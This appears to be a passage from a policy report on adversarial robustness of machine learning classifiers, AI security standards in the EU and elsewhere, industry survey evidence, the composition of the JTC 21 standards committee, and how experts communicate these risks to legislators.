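
Proved robustness comes with a larger loss of accuracy. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images as correct within a radius of 0.5, using a classifier with 67% ordinary accuracy. At a radius of 3, they could certify only 12%, and ordinary accuracy was 44%. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), a classifier's ordinary accuracy fell from 88.6% to between 48% and 70% after one form of smoothing, depending on the settings.

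Certified accuracy has continued to improve. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks with one to two billion parameters and a known limit on how fast their scores change. Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at a radius of 1. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0% at a radius of 1.25, up from 89.8%, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify than street scenes.

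A good score under attack is also weak evidence of how a classifier will handle other unusual inputs. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The majority view of the other participants matched people's answers 85–87% of the time, while the four classifiers matched them 49–51% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be about 50%, because each image made two of them give opposite answers and only one could agree with a person. The results for 17 other robust classifiers are better evidence, because those classifiers had no part in creating the images. They agreed with people 67% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between people.

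Language model defences tested against a fixed set of attacks have often looked stronger than they were. Some experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) warned that robustness training can fit specific attack types too closely.

### Managing the risk without a robust model

A company may not need a robust model if it can protect the system in other ways. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make this case with a simple cost model. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that no attack on the robust one does, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then break even when

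*z* = *Ap*.

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the robust version must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile. This threshold does not account for training the robust version, which Raff and colleagues say can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation.

In Bunzel's averages for ImageNet, the robust model loses 8.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy and labels 46.7% of attacked images correctly. Attacks would have to make up about 15% of all inputs before the robust model was better. If they made up only 1%, a successful attack would have to do about 18 times as much harm as an ordinary error for the robust model to be better. That is plausible in some businesses. Raff and colleagues explain that a bank may recover a loan it approved by mistake, but a thief can move the money out of reach.

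Raff and colleagues propose cheaper protections. A company can restrict who may use the model, have people check a random sample of its answers, or digitally sign each training example and its label so that later tampering can be detected. In one of their eight case studies, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past facial recognition at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest that fingerprints or registration in person would have prevented much of this. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) similarly recommends several layers of defence, and criticises earlier research for relying on a flawed threat model and therefore concentrating on robust models. The Belfast review gives this criticism some support, since it found that most papers on attacks assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the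 model.

Mangal and colleagues argue the opposing case, though not in direct reply. They regard resistance to tiny changes as a minimum requirement for critical uses, and cite research in which better perception models allowed stronger safety proofs for the whole system. A weak model can also undermine the protections around it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examined a security product in which an error by one small classifier could compromise the larger system.

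The cost model treats the share of attacks as fixed, but attackers may try more often once they learn that a system is easy to fool. A low attack rate today therefore does not justify leaving the system undefended for years. Raff and colleagues accept that robustness should be part of companies' long-term plans. They also make exceptions for governments, banks and suppliers whose models other companies build on.

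Their study of an antivirus program suggests another exception. Anyone could install the program at home and examine it, and they concluded that robust methods were among the few workable defences. An attacker could likewise buy a car and examine its road-sign classifier. *Lost in Vagueness* observes that an epidemiologist's model for forecasting the spread of a virus may need no such protection. Requiring robust models everywhere would therefore make some systems less accurate for little benefit.

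### What a standard can require

Current science supports requiring developers to describe the likely attackers, choose tests to match, and correct the faults those tests reveal. The experiments do not show that this process will make the system robust.

The laboratory evidence gives stronger support for requiring a test report. For the road-sign classifier, a standard could require the developer to report accuracy on 3,000 randomly chosen photographs from the intended roads, and on the same photographs after AutoAttack has altered them with a limit of 4/255. The report should name the version of the attack, describe how the developer chose the photographs, and give ordinary accuracy next to accuracy under attack. Buyers could then compare products, and a laboratory could repeat the tests.

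Thresholds are reasonable for ordinary failures in one well-defined use, if the test inputs resemble those the system will receive. For attacks, a threshold is more useful for rejecting systems than for approving them. A classifier that scores below 45% under a named attack has less than 45% robust accuracy on those images, whatever the results of other attacks, but one that scores 50% may do much worse against an attack developed next year. Passing should therefore not entitle a developer to call the product secure.

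A robustness guarantee is realistic for some small networks with a few meaningful inputs, such as an aircraft's distance and speed. For a camera system, a standard could require a certificate that changes to the image below a stated size will not alter the output, but the developer would usually have to accept more errors on unaltered images. No current method can guarantee that a system will withstand adversarial attacks in general.

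## What surveys, interviews and membership records show

A standard can improve security only if developers know about it and have the resources to follow it. Who drafts it also matters, because the drafters decide what it requires. The evidence about developers and drafters comes mainly from interviews, surveys and incomplete membership lists.

### What companies told Microsoft in 2020

Eight Microsoft employees conducted the first study of the attacks on machine learning that companies feared in practice, according to *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). For that study, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström, Lambert and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations. At each one they spoke to a developer who built models and to the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person.

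The paper's introduction reports that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems and wanted guidance. Its detailed findings give 22 of 25, excluding three government bodies that did not answer the question satisfactorily. The introduction may mistakenly give the number of satisfactory answers as the number of organisations that lacked tools. The share is almost the same either way (89% or 88%).

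Only five organisations said they had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that popular software libraries such as TensorFlow already resisted these attacks. Some companies that rented models expected the supplier to handle security. ETSI's later standard addresses this misunderstanding by specifying, for most of its provisions, which organisation is responsible.

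Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would harm each organisation most. Data poisoning received ten answers, model theft six and adversarial examples two. The published answers add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations. Nobody chose adversarial examples on physical objects, such as stickers on road signs, perhaps because none of the organisations worked with cars or drones.

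The sample included no startups, and most of the organisations were in the United States or Europe. Even if Microsoft had randomly picked the 25 organisations that answered, the true share without the right tools could have been anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Most of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields, and ten were cybersecurity companies, so ordinary companies may have been even less prepared. The paper came out in February 2020, three months before ISO and IEC's first report on the subject, so it is evidence of demand for guidance but cannot show whether standards later met that demand.

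### Awareness and documentation

Later studies also found little awareness of attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a study by Boenisch and colleagues of 72 practitioners, which concluded that the practitioners put making the system work ahead of security. Almost two-thirds of them rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers mentioned, including evasion and poisoning.

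The second set of figures comes from Appel (2025), *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, a review of research published since 2019. Appel wanted to know why the documents that accompany models and datasets rarely cover security. The best-known templates are model cards, which describe a model's purpose, performance and limits, and datasheets, which do the same for a dataset. Neither has a section on security, so a developer can complete either one without considering who might attack the model.

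In a study that Appel cites, fewer than half of the models had a model card, and fewer than 20% of the cards covered risks, limitations and biases. Writing a card takes effort, and the people who do it are often not machine learning specialists. Universities also teach little about attacks on machine learning, so even developers who want to add a security section might not know what to put in it.

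Appel proposes adding a security section to the existing templates. This would take little effort and would help assessors, who depend heavily on a provider's documents. For a hospital triage classifier, the provider could record who may change the training labels and which poisoning tests it has run. But people would still need to learn how to run those tests.

Appel also finds that practitioners do not regularly use existing documentation standards. These standards are templates such as model cards, so the finding does not show that companies ignore ISO or ETSI standards. Appel considers NIST's guidance and similar frameworks useful, but says they require a level of training that organisations often lack.

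The main security standards, EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27090, both came out in 2026, so surveys have had little time to measure their use. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, from February 2026, used industry interviews to test whether companies' security policies deal properly with attacks on machine learning and whether time, ethics and money affect what companies do. None of its four hypotheses concerned a particular standard. A survey of adoption would need to ask which standard a company follows, which tests it ran as a result and what it changed afterwards, since a company can buy a standard without acting on it.

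### What companies expect the European standards to cost

Companies' expectations are better documented. For *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 organisations that planned to comply with the AI Act's high-risk standards. The organisations had between 5 and about 4,000 employees and worked in fields such as healthcare, finance, transport and defence. They included Mistral, a French developer of language models, and Helsing, a defence company.

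Providers expected to pay about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, and founders or managers expected to spend 10–20% of their time on standards. A medical technology company put the cost of certification alone at more than €200,000, and legal technology companies reported annual costs of €200,000 to €300,000. These costs are much heavier for small companies. A cost of €100,000 is €5,000 per employee in a company of 20 and €25 in one of 4,000, although the larger company would probably have more systems to assess.

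Companies' preparations and views varied with their stage of growth as well as their size. Growing startups in high-risk industries had been preparing since mid-2023, while early-stage startups struggled to plan without clear dates and detailed guidance. Established healthcare and legal technology companies thought regulation might increase customers' trust. Newer companies were more worried that standards would hold back innovation.

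Companies were also unsure what evidence they would need to show that a model was robust. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its system but did not know which methods of validating the system's performance would be acceptable. The robustness standard is supposed to resolve this uncertainty.

The interviewees also worried about time. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study on the OECD's website, says that implementing a single standard can take a company 6 to 12 months. Kilian and colleagues expected the standards to be finished in early 2026, six to eight months before the duties were due to begin, and recommended later deadlines. The EU has since postponed the duties, but if the Commission cited a robustness standard in June 2027, providers of the first group of high-risk systems would still have only six months to implement it.

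The costs were forecasts, because the standards did not exist yet, and 23 interviews cannot establish an average for Europe. The researchers also had interests in the subject. Kilian was on the board of the German AI Association and ran CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems. Ebel worked for CertifAI and Jäck for the General Catalyst Institute. An industry association has reason to emphasise costs, while a testing company gains customers from strict requirements, so it is hard to say which way these interests would bias the results.

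### Who sits on the European committee

JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee that writes the AI Act's standards, does not publish a list of its experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct one for *Bias baked in* (2025). It searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they took part, or whom others described as taking part. It found 143, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies. In the few countries that publish lists, it also counted members of the national committees that decide how each country votes.

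| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academia and research | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 found online | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | Published list | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | Not given | Fewer organisations than Philips had branches |

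The national figures are more reliable because they come from published lists. The JTC 21 figure could be far off. Kilian and colleagues say the committee has more than 300 experts. If it had exactly 300, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 26%, if the 78 people found were the only ones, to 78%, if everyone the search missed also worked for a company or consultancy. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias in who reports membership online, but consultants have a commercial reason to advertise such work.

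European Commission officials acknowledged in their *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants", though they had no official figures. They considered an industry majority normal for technical work and said that more civil society experts took part than in work on other safety standards.

The European Commission gave a different account in February 2026, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The results are on an internal platform that requires a login, and the Commission did not say how many people answered.

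The two accounts may differ only in how they classify consultants. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample were counted as independents, industry's share would fall from 55% to 38%. But a consultant may be working for a technology company, and the committee does not require consultants to publicly disclose their clients.

Neither figure shows that a few very large companies dominate. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google, together about a tenth of the sample. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, most of which had only one representative.

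Large companies may still have influence out of proportion to their numbers. They can join several national bodies, and Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager. An official on a national committee said that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. These accounts are plausible, but they come from a little over ten interviews, some with people already critical of the process.

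Smaller interests have some support. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU funds the standards work of the European consumer, environmental and trade union organisations with a combined average of about €2.6 million a year, which covers all subjects, not only AI. These organisations can take part in drafting but cannot vote on the standards.

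### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Ombudsman investigates EU institutions, so the case concerned the Commission's supervision of the private standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. According to the Ombudsman's summary, the complaint said that the Commission had not required the two bodies to publish who sat on JTC 21 and whose interests they represented, and had failed to ensure a balance between those interests. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

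The European Commission replied that it monitored the work closely. Seven of its officials were registered as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission rejected the rules for expert groups because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude companies that provide AI systems, which hold much of the technical expertise.

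That is a good argument against the conflict-of-interest rule, but it does not justify keeping affiliations secret, because an engineer can disclose an employer and still help write a standard. The Commission's answer on disclosure was weaker. It said someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

CEN and CENELEC pointed to their public enquiries and said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards. JTC 21 has a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. But ETUC, the trade union confederation that coordinates the newsletter, notes in it that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards bodies for details.

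The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She still suggested ways to make the process more open, and on 27 November her office publicly asked the Commission to improve transparency.

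### Confidential drafts and paywalls

CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the bodies that take part. Their code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal about each other. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as a ban on revealing anyone's identity or affiliation, but the fuller wording in the Commission's reply is narrower. That wording applies when a participant uses information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. Some participants interpret the code more strictly. One told Corporate Europe Observatory that the rules were so broad that they ruled out any discussion of who was on the committee.

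Access to finished standards is a separate problem, because standards bodies usually sell them. Kilian and colleagues put the usual price at €100 to €300, so about 35 standards for the AI Act could cost a company between €3,500 and €10,500. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the harmonised standards at issue, because they formed part of EU law. ISO and IEC sued the Commission that December to protect their copyright.

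The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards with legal effect, which should now include EN 18286, the quality management standard it cited in October 2026. It argues that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because these have no legal effect and releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The court has not decided this. European Ombudsman Anjinho noted in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the judges took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

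### Company influence on the security requirements

Even if companies have the most influence on JTC 21, that influence may not weaken the security requirements. Neither of Corporate Europe Observatory's two main examples of companies trying to shape the content of standards concerns attacks on AI systems.

American technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee who had edited that standard was also the editor of the matching project in JTC 21. A second dispute concerned ISO and IEC's definition of risk, which would have let a company weigh harm to people against its own opportunities and profit. The companies lost both disputes. JTC 21 wrote its own standard, and the Commission rejected ISO's notion of risk. But according to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work on quality management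 by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted such delays, though their suspicions do not prove it.

An expert active in both JTC 21 and SC 42 said that lobbying often kept ISO and IEC standards to recommendations, because requirements cost companies money. ISO/IEC 27090, on AI security, fits this claim because it contains only guidance, but a simpler explanation could be that the committee could not agree on requirements while defences were immature.

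ETSI is a counterexample. The Commission left it out of its request for standards to support the AI Act, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had gained too much influence there. Yet ETSI kept all the requirements in the British code when it turned the code into a standard. But the British government had already consulted companies on the code, so they may have influenced it before it reached ETSI.

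Two passages in the draft European cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, could suit companies: the note on harm to organisations and the principle that lets providers justify alternatives. A company, an academic or a government expert might have proposed either passage.

A researcher would need the successive drafts, the comments on them and each commenter's employer to check whether, for example, a compulsory poisoning test became optional after several employees of one company objected. CEN and CENELEC could publish these records once a standard is finished, which would allow such checks without exposing negotiations in progress.

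## How experts and policymakers explain these risks to each other

Technical experts reach policymakers through advisory agencies, workshops, comments on drafts, testimony, research agendas, written introductions and people who change employers. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020) introduced policymakers to machine learning security in December 2020, the same month ETSI published its problem statement. An introduction conveys information in only one direction, while a workshop or comment period also lets each side find out what the other has misunderstood.

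### Whether AI flaws need their own rules

In July 2022 CSET, which had published Lohn's primer, held a workshop with Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center on attacks on AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reported the conclusions that most participants supported. Its 17 authors included people from Microsoft, NVIDIA, DeepMind, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Defense Department's AI office. Participants from OpenAI, Meta and Harvard Law School were not among the authors.

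The group discussed whether flaws in AI systems need their own procedures. The vendor of ordinary software can usually fix a flaw by correcting the faulty lines of code and sending out a patch. When a classifier misreads signs with stickers on them, the weakness comes from the combination of training data and training method, so a fix may require costly retraining and make the classifier worse at reading ordinary signs. Sometimes no fix exists. The weakness may also disappear when the developer retrains on new data, or affect one customer's version and not another's. People can also disagree about what counts as a flaw. For example, sunglasses make facial recognition less reliable, but most people who wear them aren't trying to attack the system.

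Most participants still advised against a separate system for AI flaws. Security teams already report flaws privately to vendors before publication, number the publicly known ones, and score their severity, and the group thought these procedures were broad enough for many AI flaws. It recommended that US agencies explain how AI security fits their existing powers, and that legislators leave anti-hacking law unchanged for now. The main federal law often requires "unauthorized access" to a computer, and a person can attack an AI system without it, for example by putting stickers on a road sign. Musser and colleagues expected other laws to cover malicious attacks.

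This advice lets governments use staff, databases and legal powers they already have. It works less well for flaws without a fix, because private reporting normally keeps a flaw secret until the vendor has a patch. One participant thought unfixable flaws should stay secret for longer, since publication would help attackers. Another thought users should hear about them sooner so they could protect themselves. The group did not settle this. There was also little experience to draw on, as in September 2022 Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry about a machine learning model in the US government's database of software flaws, and it concerned an email spam filter.

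### Beyond writing standards

Musser and colleagues also urged governments to "move beyond standards-writing" and provide test beds and audits. They argued that machine learning is too broad for general standards to specify how a developer should verify the security of a particular model. One alternative they cited was the Face Recognition Vendor Test, a voluntary US programme that developers can use to find biases in their models. A government could choose a few high-risk uses and build tools that let suppliers test their products for known weaknesses. For the toll-road cameras, it might keep a collection of motorway images and attacks that no supplier has seen.

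Officials would learn from such tests how vulnerable products are and whether they improve from year to year. A laboratory could also add a new attack to them without waiting for a committee to vote. But the government would have to pay for the tests and keep them current.

In Europe, Bezombes and colleagues, who advised ENISA, identified similar gaps a month earlier. They found that existing standards lacked adequate metrics and test procedures for machine learning, and that companies had no established way to trace data and model components through long supply chains. No standard adequately described the skills needed to audit or certify AI systems, and unskilled assessors could make bad assessments and distort the market. Research on adversarial examples and data poisoning was still too unsettled for complete standards, although the draft AI Act named both.

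Bezombes and colleagues wanted better standards, more research and more benchmarks, while the American group wanted governments to do more than write standards. The difference probably has more to do with law than with technical opinion, since the EU was about to make its standards part of a compulsory system and the United States was not. Advising on unfinished standards was also difficult. Bezombes and colleagues reported that it was almost impossible to read many of the drafts, so nobody could judge anything but their titles.

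By July 2026, experts were ranking standards against other measures. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues interviewed senior experts, held a workshop with 14 people from industry, government and civil society, and asked seven more how difficult each proposal would be. They then ranked the proposals by importance and by cost-effectiveness, which took account of the effort required and how much others were already doing.

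| Proposal | Rank for importance | Rank for cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 1 | Outside top ten |
| Sharing information about threats and incidents | 2 | 6 |
| Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems | 7 | Outside top ten |
| Specifications for expert red-teaming | Outside top ten | 2 |
| Technical standards for AI security | Outside top ten | 7 |
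| Standard set of terms | Outside top ten | 9 |

Participants therefore saw standards as a relatively cheap improvement but not one of the most important. Audits ranked high for importance, which fits the advice from 2022, but with so few people scoring, a small difference in rank means little. Three of the authors also work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits, and its researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. The authors disclosed this, and RAND, which employed several of them, asked independent reviewers to look for bias. Without the disclosure, an official might read the second place for red-teaming specifications as a disinterested judgement.

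Even a large panel of experts may include few policymakers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, but only 12 of the 227 who gave their type of employer worked for a government.

### The same words for different things

In 2019, NIST invited comments on its draft *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, which it later abandoned. In *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute objected that the draft described attacks as academics study them, and asked NIST to add the view of people who run systems.

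Their main example is a camera system that counts people. At a secure door, it checks that only one person enters for each badge. In a pharmacy, it measures the queue so that the manager can plan staffing. If the system often fails to notice people in winter hats, this is a security flaw at the door, because an intruder in a hat could follow an employee inside. In the pharmacy it is only a robustness problem, even if someone designs a hat to fool the camera, because anyone may enter and a wrong count harms nothing that the shop has promised to protect. By contrast, saving pictures of the people counted helps guards at the door investigate an intrusion but violates customers' privacy in the pharmacy.

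SEI therefore wanted NIST to define attacks in terms of a security policy, a statement of what a particular system has to protect. It also pointed out attacks that the draft had missed. For example, a company may keep benchmark data to check whether its model still works. An attacker who tampers with this data can make a working model appear to fail, so that the company wastes money retraining it, or can hide the fact that a model is failing. NIST's draft named only the first of these attacks.

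Some of the draft's terms conflicted with NIST's own cybersecurity glossary. The draft used "attack" to mean a method, but security specialists also use it for an actual assault on a system. SEI asked NIST to match the two vocabularies term by term. NIST's later taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals and covers more than classifiers, as SEI had wanted, though the spread of chatbots would have been reason enough to broaden the coverage. In another consultation, SEI warned that people would confuse NIST's planned AI Risk Management Framework with its older Risk Management Framework, which the new one did not follow, but NIST kept the name.

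Bezombes and colleagues found the same difficulty in Europe. Software quality standards contain measures against "data manipulation" that also help against data poisoning, but a machine learning engineer who searches the standards for "poisoning" will not find them. The group's first recommendation was a common terminology, because without one "the first risk to cybersecurity would be not understanding each other".

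Participants in the American workshop had difficulty with the word "patch". Security specialists distinguish between remediating a flaw, by patching it or taking the system out of service, and mitigating it, by making attacks rarer or less harmful, but machine learning engineers generally do not. If a carmaker's engineer tells a ministry that the company has "fixed" its road-sign classifier, the official may think the flaw is gone when the company has only made the car slow down near signs it cannot read clearly.

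Gekker and colleagues explain that "AI security" once mainly covered adversarial examples, robustness and data poisoning. They use the term for a much wider field that includes theft of models, insecure code written by AI, and agents that attack the computers they run on. A minister who promised to fund AI security in 2020 may have meant quite different work from one who promises it now. Standard terminology was still among the ten most cost-effective proposals in 2026, over six years after SEI's comments.

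### "Robustness" as a measurement and as a duty

A researcher might report that a classifier labels 62% of images correctly when AutoAttack is allowed to change each colour value by up to 4/255. This statement gives the attack, the limit on changes and the score, so another laboratory can repeat the test.

The AI Act requires companies to achieve robustness. The Commission's 2021 proposal, quoted in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), required high-risk systems to "be resilient as regards errors, faults or inconsistencies", which is impossible if taken literally. The final Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", which is achievable but harder to check, because an assessor has to know what was possible for that system. The 2022 paper also notes that the proposal treated resilience and robustness as separate, whereas the traditional engineering idea of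 resilience covers both.

Lawyers and technical advisers may read "robustness" differently. In its discussion of misuse, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) takes robustness in Article 15 to mean that a system keeps working as intended when people deliberately try to get around its safeguards. It deals with accidental failures elsewhere. The Joint Research Centre instead places attacks under cybersecurity. A ministry that asked both lawyers and technical advisers about "the robustness requirement" might therefore receive one answer about deliberate attacks and another about difficult operating conditions such as fog.

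The measurement can also appear in a system's documentation. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists the Act's duties on robustness and cybersecurity. One is to describe both in the instructions for use, for example with metrics, and to state their limitations. Another is for national authorities to have expertise in safety and cybersecurity. A buyer might therefore find the 62% in the manual, and an official should be able to understand it, but neither could learn from the Act whether 62% is an "appropriate" level.

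The result loses more detail when assessors turn the duty into checks. The stress-testing question in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* gets the same "yes" for a classifier that scored 62% and one that scored 6%. An official who sees only the completed checklist cannot tell what the attack, the limit or the score was.

### Testimony and people who change jobs

In May 2022 Andrew Moore, a vice president at Google Cloud, told the US Senate's Armed Services Committee that defending AI against adversarial attacks was "absolutely the place where the battle's being fought at the moment". Musser and colleagues quote him in their introduction, but their endnotes cite few real examples of such attacks. In September 2022 the research organisation MITRE had 15 case studies of attacks on AI, and only one resembled a real attack of a kind that researchers study. It was the manipulation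 of the chatbot Tay, which ETSI had discussed under bias. A separate database of AI incidents also had only one clear example.

Moore may still have been right, because companies have reasons to conceal attacks and may not notice them. Musser and colleagues thought MITRE's list was probably a severe undercount. But a senator who heard only the testimony would not have known how little public evidence there was.

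Most research on testimony concerns AI in general. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recordings. Topics included journalism, election deepfakes and principles for regulation, but no hearing was specifically about machine learning security. Leach found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and argues that their accounts of AI made some kinds of regulation seem infeasible or even anti-American. This is the interpretation of one researcher who is openly critical of the industry, and it is harder to verify how the testimony affected senators than who testified.

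Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes a similar dependence on industry briefings and on fellows, who are temporary staff. It reports that legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, far more than a few specialists could explain to them.

Experts who join the government can spend longer explaining a subject than a witness can. Jonathan Spring was an analyst at SEI when the 2022 workshop met and was working for CISA when the report came out. He changed jobs rather than going on secondment, but the move also put a specialist inside an agency that gives security guidance. People who move in this way can bring ideas with them. The workshop report uses an SEI guide's definition of a vulnerability as something that allows the violation of a security policy, the concept that SEI had found missing from NIST's draft.

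### How examples persuade and mislead

*Why policymakers worldwide must prioritise security for AI*, a post from 2023 or later on the OECD's AI policy website, OECD.AI, is a good example of how writers present attacks to policymakers. It opens with a robot that "attempted an escape", an astronauts' assistant that behaved unexpectedly, manipulated Tesla cars, a chatbot that gave dangerous advice about eating disorders, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay. It then describes the threat of "AI attacks" as pervasive. The post carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the OECD's views.

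Only the Tesla and Tay cases clearly involve somebody manipulating the system. The eating-disorder chatbot harmed users, or could have, but the post mentions no attacker. A policymaker who responded with rules against hackers would not have protected the chatbot's users, who needed it to be better tested and supervised.

The post's main illustration is also slightly wrong. It describes a damaged stop sign that a "compromised" AI system classifies as a green light, but in an evasion attack, the attacker changes the sign and does not need to touch the system. This matters to a minister deciding what to require, because passwords and secure servers, which keep intruders out of a computer, can't stop someone from putting stickers on a road sign.

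The post repeats the claim, from the introduction to Microsoft's 2020 study, that 25 out of 28 businesses lacked the right security tools, but that figure does not match the study's detailed findings. The post also cites a Gartner survey in which 41% of organisations had experienced an AI privacy breach or security incident. This does not show how common attacks on models are, because the 41% could include privacy breaches that involved no such attack, such as an employee pasting customer records into a chatbot.

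Several of the post's charts come from AIShield, which sells AI security products. The post also recommends security platforms and links to AIShield's white paper. A vendor may know the subject well and be right, but it benefits if readers overestimate the danger. The post briefly and accurately explains evasion, poisoning and model theft, and correctly says that these weaknesses are fundamental, not ordinary bugs, and that foolproof defences are hard to build. It would have informed policymakers better if it had separated accidents from attacks and laboratory demonstrations from real events.

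### What legislators respond to

The largest relevant experiment, Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), tested what gets legislators' attention. Working with a think tank, the researchers emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI. They randomly assigned offices to receive a story, expert information or only a description of the think tank, and randomly varied whether the email emphasised technological competition or ethics. They measured engagement by clicks and webinar sign-ups. Compared with the plain description, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, a difference small enough that the researchers called the two equally effective.

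*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that one of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. None of the emails was about attacks on AI. The experiment also measured legislators' interest rather than their understanding, since a legislator can click on a link and misread the page.

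*The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites* (Cruz, 2025) tested how personal stories and statistics affect elected officials in Chile. About 300 officials read about a public hospital. Some read that one patient had a very bad experience but only about 1% of users complained. The others read that the patient's experience was excellent but about 20% complained. The first group rated the hospital 4.3 out of 10 and the second rated it 6.8, so the patient's story affected ratings more than the twentyfold difference in complaints. In a second test, officials remembered a personal story better than a statistic, scoring 0.79 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 2. A third test, on which of two headlines they would read, found no significant effect.

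Cruz's conclusion that politicians ignore statistics goes a little too far. In the first test, the story and the complaint rate always changed together, in opposite directions, so the test shows which had more influence but not whether the rate had any. Only about 13% of the officials who received the invitation replied, and the questions were not about AI.

Other studies suggest that neither stories nor expertise always persuades policymakers. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories can reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. *Limits of Lobbying* describes two earlier studies, and neither found that expertise alone reliably changes what legislators do. In one of them, lobbyists' conversations with legislators' staff changed positions when held over dinner, but not when held in the capitol building.

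Studies of AI policy have mostly focused on topics other than communication about machine learning security. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that US state AI committees wrote about risks in less depth than benefits. On government services, for example, 30 states (83%) covered benefits and 17 (47%) covered risks, such as privacy, leaks, overreliance and lost jobs. *How new issues become polarized* surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states to learn how AI becomes a partisan issue. Neither study tested whether legislators understand adversarial examples, data poisoning or robustness, or how they respond to explanations of them.

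### Vivid incidents and calibrated statements

A calibrated statement gives the likelihood of an event and the quality of the evidence. If Cruz's results carry over to AI, vivid incidents are easier to remember and have more influence on judgement. They also show a busy legislator why a technical subject matters. But they can mislead, because they are memorable however rare they are. An official who remembers Tay's story may still not know whether such attacks happen once a decade or every day. Schiff and Schiff's results suggest that experts get nearly as much attention when they send facts instead of stories.

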